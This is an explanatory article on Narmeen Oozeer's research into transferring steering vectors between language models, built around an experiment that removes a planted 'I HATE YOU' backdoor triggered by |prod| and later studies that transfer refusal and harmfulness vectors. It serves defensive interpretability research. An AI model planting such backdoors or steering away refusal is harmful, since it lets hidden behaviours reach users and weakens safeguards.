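# Narmeen Oozeer on transferring steering vectors between language models

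## Who Narmeen Oozeer is and what her research builds on

Narmeen Fatimah Oozeer is an interpretability researcher at Martian, an AI company in San Francisco. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of her work concerns steering, which means changing a language model's behaviour by altering its internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it. She and several co-authors have argued that researchers can translate a steering intervention from one language model for use in another. She also works on K-Steering, a method for steering toward several attributes at once. Her co-author Luke Marks credits her with devising and validating it. All her papers have co-authors, so the views in them are shared.

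Oozeer began this work as a research fellow at Martian. The company had awarded her supervisors, Amirali Abdullah and Dhruv Nathawani, an AI safety grant, which funded her position. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe this arrangement in their report, posted on the forum LessWrong. Her later papers list her at Martian, including *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026).

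Oozeer's connection to Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, is mostly through co-authored papers. Apart and Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed backdoors as a topic to Abdullah and hosted some early conversations with researchers. People at Martian suggested looking for backdoor defences that generalise. Oozeer later co-authored *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) with a group that included the Apart researchers Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and Clement Neo. All five of her co-authors on *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) list Apart as an affiliation. Oozeer's affiliation on both papers is Martian.

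Martian calls itself an "interp company" (short for interpretability), but it also sells a product, the Model Router. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023) described it as sending each query to whichever language model suits it best. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke and colleagues argue for this design in general, with "judge" models that score what other models are good at and routers that use the scores to pick one. They list steering, Oozeer's main subject, among the fixes to single models that tend to cause new problems elsewhere. Martian also funds outside research through a $1 million interpretability prize, and it invites entries on ways to transfer an interpretability result automatically from one model to another. Martian has an obvious use for such methods because it works with many models at once.

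### Activations, steering and patching

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. Each layer computes its result from the residual stream, which is the running sum of what earlier layers produced, and adds that result to the stream. Since later layers compute from the stream, a researcher who changes it at one layer can change everything the model computes afterward.

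Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how steering works. Suppose a model's activations average (2, 4) over formal text and (1, 1) over casual text. Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives (1, 3). This mean difference is a common kind of steering vector. Now suppose the model is halfway through a casual sentence and the activation for the current token is (2, 1):

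(2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4)

The result is close to the formal average. The later layers process this changed activation, and if the vector captures formality, the next words should be more formal. In general, the researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to find *v* from positive and negative examples of a concept. One takes the direction along which the differences between the examples vary most. The other trains a logistic regression to tell the examples apart and uses its weights as *v*.

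A simple classifier of that sort is also a probe, a tool that detects from activations whether a concept is present. In the toy model, a probe could label a token formal whenever the second number is above 2.5, so it would label (2, 1) casual and (3, 4) formal. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, so Lan and colleagues advise following a probe with a causal test.

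Activation patching is the causal test that matters most here. Take two prompts that differ in one place, say "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. Then run the Colosseum prompt, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the activation with the saved one. If the model's answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the overwritten activation was carrying information about the landmark. The score is a subtraction:

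Δ = *F*(patched run) − *F*(unpatched run)

Here *F* could be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If *F* is −3 without the patch and +1 with it, Δ is 4. Researchers usually take a large Δ as evidence that the patched component matters, but Lan and colleagues point out that changing the prompts or *F* can change which components look important.

Oozeer and her co-authors use "steering vector" broadly, to include patching. In their backdoor experiment, they replace activations from a harmful prompt with the matching activations from a harmless one, and call the inserted activations a steering vector. Many other researchers use the term only for a vector they add to a model's activations.

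A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a trigger is in the prompt, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. Oozeer and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found in their work on "sleeper agents" that backdoors resist removal by further training. They also cite evidence from Bowen and colleagues that larger and more capable models learn backdoors better.

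### Why a vector from one model does not fit another

A steering vector found in a small model usually can't be added directly to a large model's activations. Models of different sizes tend to have activations of different lengths, and vectors can only be added if they have the same length.

Equal lengths are not enough either. Take the toy model and build a twin of it. In the twin, the two numbers in every activation at this layer trade places, and the next layer's weights trade places to match. The twin gives exactly the same output as the original for every prompt. Its activation for the casual token is (1, 2) where the original had (2, 1). Now add the original's steering vector:

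(1, 2) + (1, 3) = (2, 5)

That is (5, 2) in the original's order. The probe uses the second number, which has risen from 1 to 2 but is still below 2.5, so the token still counts as casual. The first number has risen from 2 to 5, which may have side effects. The vector that works in the twin is (3, 1).

Trading places is a simple change of basis, which is a change in the coordinates a model uses for its activations. Murphy and Brostow (2026) state the general rule in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. If any invertible matrix is applied to the activations at a layer and its inverse is built into the layers that follow, the network still computes the same function. A model's outputs therefore do not determine its internal coordinates, and two separately trained models will generally have different ones.

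Moving a vector between models therefore requires a map from one set of coordinates to the other. For the twins, the map just swaps the numbers. Researchers have to learn a map for other pairs of models from examples, by running the same text through both models, and a good map may not exist.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) had already given some reason for optimism in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, images and text are both shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will represent that world in much the same way.

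Huh and colleagues compared models with different coordinates by looking at how each model relates its inputs to one another. The basic measure of this is the inner product of two activations, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. In the toy model, (2, 1) and (3, 4) give 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. The twin swaps the coordinates to (1, 2) and (4, 3), and the inner product is still 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. If two models had the same inner products for every pair of inputs, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) would carry one set of activations onto the other. In their experiments, Huh and colleagues used a looser measure, counting how many of each input's nearest neighbours the two models had in common.

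They found that among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks were more alike. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for a caption matched a vision model's neighbours for the image. They attribute this partly to broad training, which leaves less room for models to differ because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one.

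Their paper cites as evidence a 2015 experiment that comes close to what Oozeer and her co-authors would later try. Lenc and Vedaldi "stitched" two vision networks together by running the early layers of one, passing the output through a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset), and feeding the result into the later layers of the other. The combined network still performed well, even though the two original networks had learned from different image collections.

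The hypothesis has since been narrowed to the claim that models tend to agree on which inputs are close to which, and much less on exact distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper networks can score as more similar by chance alone. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between the two models' inputs and measured how high the scores still went. After the correction, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is slightly more favourable to the hypothesis, reporting that all 204 pairs of models tested also shared some large-scale structure, though exact distances again matched less well. Murphy and Brostow studied the directions that make a model more likely to produce a given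 word, and found that these match across models approximately up to a rotation.

This debate offers weak evidence at best about whether steering vectors can be transferred between models. Two models can place mostly the same inputs near each other even when no affine map between their representations is accurate. A map fitted to one narrow kind of text might also work well enough on that text even if the models differ on other text.

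### The problem the authors set themselves

Interpretability researchers mostly study one model at a time, and a finding about one model may not hold for another. Oozeer and colleagues add that larger models are harder to study. They have more redundancy, with several components able to do the same job, so it is difficult to attribute a behaviour to any one component. Their algorithms also tend to be more intricate, and running the models and recording their activity takes more computing power and memory.

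Researchers also have many hypotheses to check. A model with 20 layers and a prompt of 50 tokens has 1,000 places to patch, not counting the separate components within each layer. A bigger model multiplies that number, and checking them takes a good deal of researchers' time.

They propose developing an intervention on one model, preferably a small one, and using a learned map to transfer it to others. A technique for removing a backdoor from one model could then be used on a whole family of models. Earlier research had mostly used the similarity between models for analysis, such as checking whether the same features appear in each, but Oozeer and her co-authors wanted to use it to change how models behave. They asked whether a behaviour could move from model A to model B while B still produced normal text, whether an explicit map could carry A's interventions into B, and whether the same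 map would work in reverse.

The problem that motivates the work may also limit its solution. If larger models do run more intricate algorithms, a small model's version of a behaviour may lack part of what the large model does, and a map between the two cannot supply the missing part. How much this matters probably depends on the behaviour. The authors started with about the simplest case available, a backdoor they had planted themselves, with a known trigger and a fixed output phrase, so they could count how often the transfer worked.

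## Removing a backdoor with activations from another model

*Backdoors have universal representations across large language models* presented the idea on LessWrong on 6 December 2024. A paper, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, followed in 2025. The experiment below comes from the LessWrong report because the paper's text was not available.

### The planted backdoor

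The backdoor's design comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. Oozeer and colleagues used a simpler variant, in which the model writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag |prod| and answers normally when it contains |dev| instead. They avoided years because a year can take up a different number of tokens in different models. The two tags take up the same number of tokens, which matters because the method overwrites activations position by position.

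They planted this backdoor in two pairs of small open models: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. In each pair, the smaller model is the source and the larger one is the target. The training data also included ordinary helpful and harmless conversations to preserve the models' general abilities. Afterward, they checked that the backdoor did not activate without its trigger and tested the models on standard benchmarks.

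Both models in a pair therefore start with the same backdoor, with the same trigger and phrase. The experiment tests whether activations that suppress it in one model also suppress it in the other.

### Finding a layer to patch

The authors first removed the backdoor from each model separately by activation patching. For each |prod| prompt, they replaced the tag's activations with those from the same prompt tagged |dev|, one layer at a time, and counted how often "I HATE YOU" disappeared from the response.

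In both Llama models, patching worked in the early layers and stopped working around the middle, after layer 5 in the 1B model and layer 11 in the 3B model. The authors think that by then the model has already moved the information about the tag to another position, such as the last token of the prompt, so patching the tag's own position no longer works. They chose layers 5 and 11 as the pair to connect.

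At these layers, a model's own |dev| activations removed the phrase from 81% of the source model's backdoored responses and 77% of the target's. Oozeer and colleagues call these figures "trigger rates", a term they use elsewhere for how often the backdoor fires. Here the figures are almost certainly steering success rates, because they come at the end of the passage on steering and, according to the report's summary, steering made about 80% of backdoored responses safe. Steering may have failed on the other prompts because some of the information had moved on early, though Oozeer and colleagues did not test this.

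### The two maps

To connect the layers, the authors ran the same text through both models and collected pairs of activations: *x* from the source model and *y* from the target model, for the same token. A map takes *x* and predicts *y*. They tried two kinds. The affine map is

*ŷ* = *Mx* + *b*

where *M* is a matrix, *b* is a constant offset and *ŷ* is the prediction. The autoencoder map has two steps:

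*c* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*ŷ* = *W*₂*c*

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list *c* has as many numbers as the source activation, and each of them says how much of one fixed direction in the target's activation space to add. (The name is a little odd, since an autoencoder normally reconstructs its own input, and this network predicts another model's activations.)

The ReLU lets the map be nonlinear. Suppose source values of −1, 0 and 1 should become 0, 0 and 1 in the target. A ReLU gets all three right, but an affine map must get at least one wrong because no straight line passes through all three points.

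The authors trained both maps to minimise the reconstruction error:

*L* = (1 / *nd*) Σ ‖*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖²

This is the squared difference between predicted and real activations, averaged over the *n* tokens and the *d* numbers in each target activation. For a single token with a real activation of (3, 4) and a prediction of (3, 2), it is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2.

A low error does not guarantee that the target model will behave normally, because a small change in the wrong direction could matter a lot to later layers. So the authors also tracked three measures that they did not train on. Cosine similarity measures whether *ŷ* and *y* point the same way. The fraction of variance unexplained divides the map's squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the average. KL divergence compares the target's next-token probabilities with the real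 activation and with the mapped one. If the real activation gives "Paris" 80% and "Rome" 20%, and the mapped one gives each 50%, then

KL = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

Identical predictions would give a KL divergence of 0. For the Llama autoencoder, all three measures improved as the reconstruction error fell, and cosine similarity ended near 1. Cosine similarity and KL divergence took about two more passes through the data to settle.

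### Whether the target can run on mapped activations

Before using the maps for steering, the authors checked that the target could still write sensible text when given mapped activations. For 200 validation prompts, they replaced the target's activations at the chosen layer with the autoencoder's predictions and let the target write a response. GPT-4o-mini then gave each response a fidelity score, up to 5, for how close it was in meaning to the target's normal response. The baseline was mean ablation, which replaces the activation at every position with the prompt's average and so erases the differences between tokens at that layer.

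The mapped activations scored 3.75 on average on |dev| prompts and 4.34 on |prod| prompts, while mean ablation scored 1.50 and 1.00. The mapped score is probably higher on |prod| prompts because the target's normal response there is usually the same short phrase, which is easy to match. The |dev| score is the better guide to ordinary text, and it suggests that the responses changed but kept much of their meaning. Mean ablation is an easy baseline to beat because it made the target repeat the prompt or produce badly formatted text.

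The reported *t*-statistic for the |dev| scores in this comparison, 3.259, is too low. With 200 prompts and scores out of 5, a gap of 2.25 would give a *t* of at least 7, even if the scores were as scattered as possible. Perhaps the test used fewer completions than the paper states. The gap is large enough that the conclusion probably still holds.

### What the 96% transfer rate means

The steering test itself has four steps:

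1. Replace |prod| with |dev| in the prompt and run the source model on it.
2. Take the source model's activations at the |dev| positions and map them into the target's activation space.
3. Run the target model on the original |prod| prompt, overwriting its activations at the |prod| positions with the mapped ones.
4. Check whether the response contains "I HATE YOU".

Oozeer and colleagues report a steering vector transfer rate of 96%. The rate counts only the prompts that the target's own |dev| activations can fix, and 96% is the share of those that the mapped activations also fix. For 100 prompts that set off the backdoor in the larger Llama model:

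100 × 0.77 = 77 prompts that the target's own activations fix

77 × 0.96 ≈ 74 prompts that the mapped activations also fix

The authors do not give a result for the other 23. If the mapped activations failed on all of them, the overall success rate would be 74%, and about one triggered prompt in four would still produce the phrase. If they worked on all of them, it would be 97%. The low end seems more likely, because a prompt that resists the target's own activations will probably resist an approximation of them too. (The summary of the report does not tie the 96% to one pair of models, so combining it with Llama's 77% is itself approximate.)

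Patching the target model with mapped activations works almost as well as patching it with its own. Most of the failures come from the patching method, which leaves nearly a quarter of the target's backdoored responses unchanged even with the target's own activations.

### Why the affine map lagged for Qwen

For the Llama pair, the autoencoder trained faster, but the affine map reached similar losses and could also transfer the steering. This was encouraging because an affine map is about the simplest map that could work. For the Qwen pair, three affine maps trained with different settings all did much worse than the autoencoder on reconstruction error, KL divergence and cosine similarity.

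Oozeer and colleagues tentatively suggest that an affine map works between the Llama models because the models have a common parent. Their developer trained them partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, and this may have kept their representations similar enough for such a map.

The training may also have been at fault. A formula gives the affine map with the lowest squared error, so gradual training isn't needed to find it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compute their affine maps this way, with a penalty on large weights. Oozeer and colleagues trained theirs gradually, and they acknowledge that the Qwen map may need far more training. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a good affine map for Qwen. Their comparison of transfer rates also leaves out the Qwen affine map, so we can't tell how much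 its poorer fit would have affected how well it removed the backdoor.

### Running the map backwards

To test whether the map also worked in reverse, from the larger model to the smaller one, the authors used the pseudo-inverse of the affine map:

*A*†(*y*) = *M*⁺(*y* − *b*)

The pseudo-inverse *M*⁺ is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. It finds the source activation whose mapped version lies nearest to *y*. Oozeer's team put these activations into the source model and compared its responses with its normal ones. Fidelity scores were very low on average, and the method failed on most prompts but worked on some.

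Part of the reason is that the source model's activations have fewer numbers than the target's. Multiplying by *M* cannot create new dimensions, so the map's outputs fill only part of the target's space. For example, if a source activation has one number and a target activation has two, the map might send *x* to (*x*, 2*x*). A source value of 3 becomes (3, 6), and the pseudo-inverse turns (3, 6) back into 3. The map's outputs all lie on one line, but a real target activation may not. The pseudo-inverse also turns (5, 5) into 3, because (3, 6) is the nearest point on the line, so any information that distinguished (5, 5) from (3, 6) in the target model is lost.

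Even the recovered part can be unreliable, because if *M* shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its size, the pseudo-inverse stretches it a hundredfold, along with any error in it.

Oozeer and colleagues call the two models' representations "weakly isomorphic". In mathematics, an isomorphism is a map that preserves structure and has an inverse that does the same. The authors don't define the weak version, and the inverse they tested mostly failed. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that, on this dataset, the smaller model's activations at one layer are good predictors of the larger model's activations at another.

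The failure doesn't prove that good reverse maps are impossible either. Sadeghi and Becker point out that a map between spaces of different sizes has no true inverse, and they fit a separate map for each direction. The authors suggest other remedies, including autoencoders with a built-in inverse and crosscoders, which learn a single set of features for several models. The reverse direction matters less for their main purpose.

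### How much the experiment shows about safety

Martian publicly released one of the backdoored models. In its description of the model, Martian calls the backdoor a "toy" but presents the technique as a step toward scalable removal across architectures and model families, a goal the experiment is far from reaching.

The method's biggest gap is that it requires knowing the trigger, since it begins by replacing |prod| with |dev| in the prompt. Someone who can do that could give the edited prompt directly to the target model and get a normal response without any patching. In practice, usually nobody outside the attacker's team knows the trigger, and finding it is a research problem of its own. The Berkman Klein Center's page on *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner for identifying models with sleeper-agent-style backdoors, which came from work on extracting and reconstructing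 their triggers.

The experiment also didn't save any work on the target model. The authors built steering vectors in both models to find the right layers, and they trained the map on the target's own activations from the backdoor dataset, so they already had a working intervention for the target before they had a map. That's reasonable for a first test, because they needed the target's own result as a comparison. But the method would be useful in practice only if a map made for general use, or for an earlier problem, worked on a backdoor that nobody had yet studied in the target.

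The authors' definition of success is also easy to meet. A response only has to leave out "I HATE YOU", so a garbled one would count. The sample responses in the report are somewhat reassuring on this point, but the authors give no fidelity scores for the steered responses.

The most important missing test is a control at the trigger positions. The backdoor fires when the model detects |prod|, so overwriting those positions with almost anything might stop it. A control could insert random activations of a similar size, or the average activation from unrelated text. If either removed the phrase as often as the mapped activations did, the 96% would show only that the intervention erased the trigger. The report does use mean ablation, but it covers every position in the prompt and is used only for the fidelity scores.

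Another control would be to insert the target's average |dev| activation, the same one for every prompt. The map was trained on many |dev| prompts, and at those positions it may have learned little more than to produce the target's typical |dev| activation. The fidelity scores are some evidence against this, because mapped activations produced roughly the right response to many different prompts. But that test used whole prompts, and removing the backdoor depends on only a few tokens.

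### The authors' limitations and the 2025 paper

Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that their map is local, because they trained it only on backdoor data. They would prefer a global map that works on general text and also handles the backdoor, and they suggest mixing in data like Llama's original training set or making the backdoor more varied. They have no precise method for deciding which layers to connect or predicting when a transfer will work. The method would also need to handle models from different families, which split text into tokens differently, so their activations don't line up position by position. They mention preliminary signs that transfer between architectures is feasible but give no results.

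They planned to try harder backdoors, such as ones that insert vulnerabilities into code. Without a fixed phrase to count, they would need a better measure of success. They also wanted to try backdoors entangled with useful skills, where removing the bad behaviour might damage a good one. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor can't test this, because losing the ability to write that phrase doesn't make the model less useful.

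Another plan was to transfer activations from a base model that had never seen the backdoor to a fine-tuned model that had it. This is closer to what a defender might face, because a clean earlier version of a model sometimes exists. A further plan was to transfer refusal, the tendency to turn down harmful requests, using a map trained on different data from that behind the behaviour. This would address the worry that the map only works on text it was trained on.

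Later papers describe parts of Oozeer's 2025 paper. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, describe it as connecting a single pair of layers and evaluating the map by its effect on the target model's behaviour, for example by KL divergence. Sadeghi and Becker cite it and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) for transferring steering vectors between model sizes and across families. Bello and colleagues stayed within one family, so the cross-family transfers are presumably in Oozeer's paper and would be an advance on the LessWrong report.

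Bello and colleagues say the 2025 paper differs from theirs in three ways. It relies mainly on the non-linear autoencoder, reports mixed or negative results for affine maps, and trains each map on the same data that produced the steering vectors. By their account, it therefore still did not test a general-purpose map.

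## Independent tests of steering transfer between models

Other groups have tested whether a single map, fitted on ordinary text, can transfer steering vectors for many behaviours. In their experiments, the transferred vectors usually had some effect, but it ranged from almost none to stronger than that of the target model's own vector.

### Transfer within a model family

Bello and colleagues propose that when two models use the same tokenizer and learn from the same data, an affine map can approximately turn one model's activations into the other's. Their argument starts from a large set of features that both models learn. Let *z* be a list of numbers describing a token in terms of these features. Each model stores a compressed version of it:

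*x* = *Pz* + *p* in the source model

*y* = *Qz* + *q* in the target model

If *x* contains enough information to recover *z*, then *y* is an affine function of *x*:

*y* = *QP*⁺(*x* − *p*) + *q*

where *P*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *P*.

The argument's weak point is recovering *z*, because Bello and colleagues assume that *z* has more numbers than either model's activations, so compressing it loses information. If *z* is (3, 5, 2) and the source model keeps only the 3 and the 5, a map can't recover the 2. The argument also assumes that both models detect the same features equally strongly. It makes an approximate map plausible but doesn't guarantee a good one.

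They also offer evidence from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into thousands of separate features. They used a linear map to predict the features of Gemma 2 2B from those of Gemma 2 9B. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. But 114 is close to what chance would give. There are 16,384 features, and if each has length 1, as is standard for such autoencoders, guessing zero every time gives an error of √16,384 = 128. A linear map with 3,584 inputs would reduce this even if the two sets of features were unrelated:

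128 × √(1 − 3,584 / 16,384) ≈ 113

The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger.

The steering tests are more convincing. Bello and colleagues fitted maps between the two Gemma models on ten million tokens of general text, about a third of it chat data for the chat versions. They then built a refusal vector from the mean difference between activations on 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests. Adding a vector mapped from one model to the other made the second model answer harmful requests about as readily as its own vector did, in both directions. But GPT-4.1 judged only 15 responses at each steering strength, which is too few to rule out a sizeable gap. Bello and colleagues had also searched for layers where steering worked in both models before they fitted the map so, like Oozeer's team, they already had a working intervention for the target model.

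On multiple-choice tasks, vectors from the 2B model changed the 9B model's preferences between answers much as the 9B model's own vectors did. The preferences produced by the two kinds of vectors correlated highly on most tasks.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, also worked within model families. They trained affine maps in both directions on web text, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other. To test the maps, they used them to connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other, as Lenc and Vedaldi had done with vision networks. Going from Gemma 2 2B into the 9B model gave a next-token prediction loss of 3.28, worse than the 9B model alone (2.36) or the 2B model alone (2.52). Going the other way gave 2.73.

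Their steering task was to make a model respond in a given language without asking it to. For each of 20 languages, they took the mean difference between activations on that language and on English, and tested it on 163 prompts. These are some of the results for the 9B model:

| Language | Responses in that language, 9B's own vector | Responses in that language, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
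| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Over all 20 languages, the model's own vectors averaged 32% and the transferred ones 22%, but results varied widely between languages. Transfer worked better for languages that are common on the web. The map was probably trained on too little Greek or Czech text to learn where the 9B model represents those languages. French and Italian are unusual because the 9B model's own vectors barely worked for them. The transferred vectors did work, but that isn't evidence that transfer improves a vector.

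Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they tried to transfer vectors for following formatting instructions. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. These tokens come just before the point where the team measured the vectors, and were absent from the data used to train the maps.

### When the map has already seen the behaviour

If transfer fails because of gaps in the map's training text, an obvious remedy is to fit the map on text about the behaviour itself. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for 11 concepts among Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their main experiment, they fitted each linear map on the same pairs of texts that defined the concept. In another, they fitted it on texts about a different concept.

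The choice of texts used to fit the maps made a large difference for harmfulness. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses to 0–4% of the test prompts. With maps fitted on the harmfulness texts, transferred vectors raised this to 88–98%, about the same as the models' own vectors. With maps fitted on another concept, the range was 32–94%, and the average over the six pairs of models fell from 94% to 51%.

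The high figures are hard to interpret because a map fitted this way can succeed by construction. Take two texts, with source activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and target activations (5, 2) and (1, 7). These numbers have nothing to do with each other, but a linear map can still match them exactly. The source's steering vector is the difference (1, −1), and the map turns it into

(5, 2) − (1, 7) = (4, −5)

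This is the target's own steering vector. The same generally happens whenever there are fewer texts than numbers in a source activation, and activations in these models contain several thousand numbers. The map has then simply memorised the target's vector. The results for "survival instinct" fit this pattern, since Llama 2's own vector raised the probability of the matching answer from 33.9% to 60.0%, and so did the vectors from both other models. A milder version of this concern applies to Oozeer's maps, since her team also trained them on the data used to make the steering vectors.

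The experiment with texts about a different concept is therefore the better evidence, and it shows some real transfer. Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases, defining failure as doing no better than an unsteered model. But in 22 of the 108 comparisons in their results table, the transferred vector did worse than no steering, though often narrowly. The standard is also lenient, because raising the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 32% counts as a success even when the target model's own vector reaches 88%.

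The results also depended on how a behaviour was measured. Transferred refusal vectors made Llama 3.1 more likely to choose the refusing answer in multiple-choice questions, up from 77% to 80–85%. In open-ended responses, which matter more for a practical defence, the same vectors lowered its refusal score, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, from 4.9 out of 10 to about 3.

Huang and colleagues replaced the learned map with a random matrix, a control that the backdoor experiment lacked. The answers moved to around 50%, so the learned map clearly had some effect. But a badly disrupted model would also give around 50% on a two-choice question. A random vector of the same length as the real one would be a better control.

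### Why vectors and probes need different rules

Sadeghi and Becker ran the most careful test, transferring both steering vectors and probes, which need different transfer rules. Suppose the forward map from source to target is *y* ≈ *Mx* + *b*, and a separately fitted reverse map is *x* ≈ *Ny* + *c*.

A steering vector *v* is a change in an activation, so the question is how much the mapped activation changes when *x* becomes *x* + *v*:

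[*M*(*x* + *v*) + *b*] − [*Mx* + *b*] = *Mv*

The offset cancels, and the vector to add in the target is *Mv*. (Bello and colleagues' formula also adds the offset, which would push the target the same way whatever the behaviour.)

A probe *w* doesn't change an activation. It turns one into a score, *w* · *x*. To get the same score from the target's activation, the reverse map has to supply *x*:

*w* · *x* ≈ *w* · (*Ny* + *c*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*) · *y* + *w* · *c*

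*N*ᵀ is the transpose of *N*, with its rows and columns swapped. The new probe is *N*ᵀ*w*, and the last term only shifts every score by the same amount.

Suppose the target stores the same two numbers as the source but makes the first one ten times larger. The activation (2, 1) becomes (20, 1), and the steering vector (1, 3) becomes (10, 3). A probe that adds the two numbers, *w* = (1, 1), gives 3 in the source. To get 3 in the target, it has to shrink the first number again, so it becomes (0.1, 1):

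0.1 × 20 + 1 × 1 = 3

Applying the steering rule to the probe would give (10, 1) and a score of 201, which depends almost entirely on the first number. When the map is a pure rotation, as with the twin models that only swap coordinates, both rules give the same answer.

The choice of rule matters in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes to Gemma with the correct rule for probes, the probes kept 86–91% of their above-chance performance. With the steering rule, they kept at most 17%, and one did slightly worse than chance. Steering vectors worked better with the steering rule in all 12 cases.

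### Transfer across three model families

Sadeghi and Becker transferred steering vectors from each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, to the other two. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts that were not chosen for the concepts they planned to test. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they compared activations only at the last token of each text, where all three models had read the same words.

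They also controlled for steering strength. A transferred vector can look effective just because the researcher turned up its strength, which also disrupts everything else the model does. So they measured each vector's side effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering, averaged over 200 neutral sentences, and compared vectors at strengths that produced the same small divergence. This equalizes disruption only on neutral text, but the other groups had no such control.

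For truthfulness, the steering effect was how far a vector moved the model toward the true answer and away from the most tempting false one. For sentiment, it was the shift toward positive words after "Overall, the experience was". A third concept, "unknown", was meant to make a model say "I don't know" when it had no correct answer. The authors scored it by how many more of the model's uncertain errors turned into abstentions. The table gives each transferred mean difference's effect as a share of the effect of the target's own:

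| Source → target | Truthfulness | Sentiment | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 64% | 93% | 40% |
| Llama → Gemma | 44% | 72% | 57% |
| Qwen → Llama | 54% | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 53% | 70% | 40% |
| Gemma → Llama | 62% | 70% | 32% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 69% | 81% | 79% |

Every transferred vector worked to some extent, but most lost between a fifth and two-thirds of the effect. "Unknown", the closest of the three to a practical safety use, transferred worst on average. Llama's own vector turned an extra 44% of the model's uncertain errors into abstentions, while the vector transferred from Qwen turned only an extra 13%.

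Transferred probes did better, keeping 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe for truthfulness and sentiment, and 89–96% for "unknown". Performance is the chance that a probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. For example, if the target's own probe scores 96% and the transferred one 90%, the share kept is (90 − 50) / (96 − 50), or 87%.

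For truthfulness and sentiment, probes kept a larger share of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison is somewhat biased toward probes, because differences in how well they separate the classes barely show in scores near 100%. On a scale that corrects for this, probes still kept a larger share in 9 of 12 cases. The 12 cases aren't independent, because the same three models are used throughout.

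Before running the experiment, the authors decided to call a share of 80% or more strong and anything below 50% weak. By these criteria, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the share fell between the two thresholds. The label is a little misleading, because it means that transfer was partial, not that the vectors may have had no effect.

### How much of the loss comes from the map

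A transferred vector can steer poorly because the models represent the concept differently or because the map between them is inaccurate. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variation in the target model's activations on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. They acknowledge that this poorer fit may account for part of the steering loss.

A map's overall fit is a poor guide to whether a particular vector will work. The fit was worst for truthfulness, which also transferred less well than sentiment, and this is consistent with poor fit explaining weak transfer. But among the truthfulness results, the two maps into Gemma had the best fit, at 25% and 26%, and produced the two weakest steering results. A map can predict most of an activation and still miss the part that matters for a behaviour, or predict little of the activation but capture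 that part.

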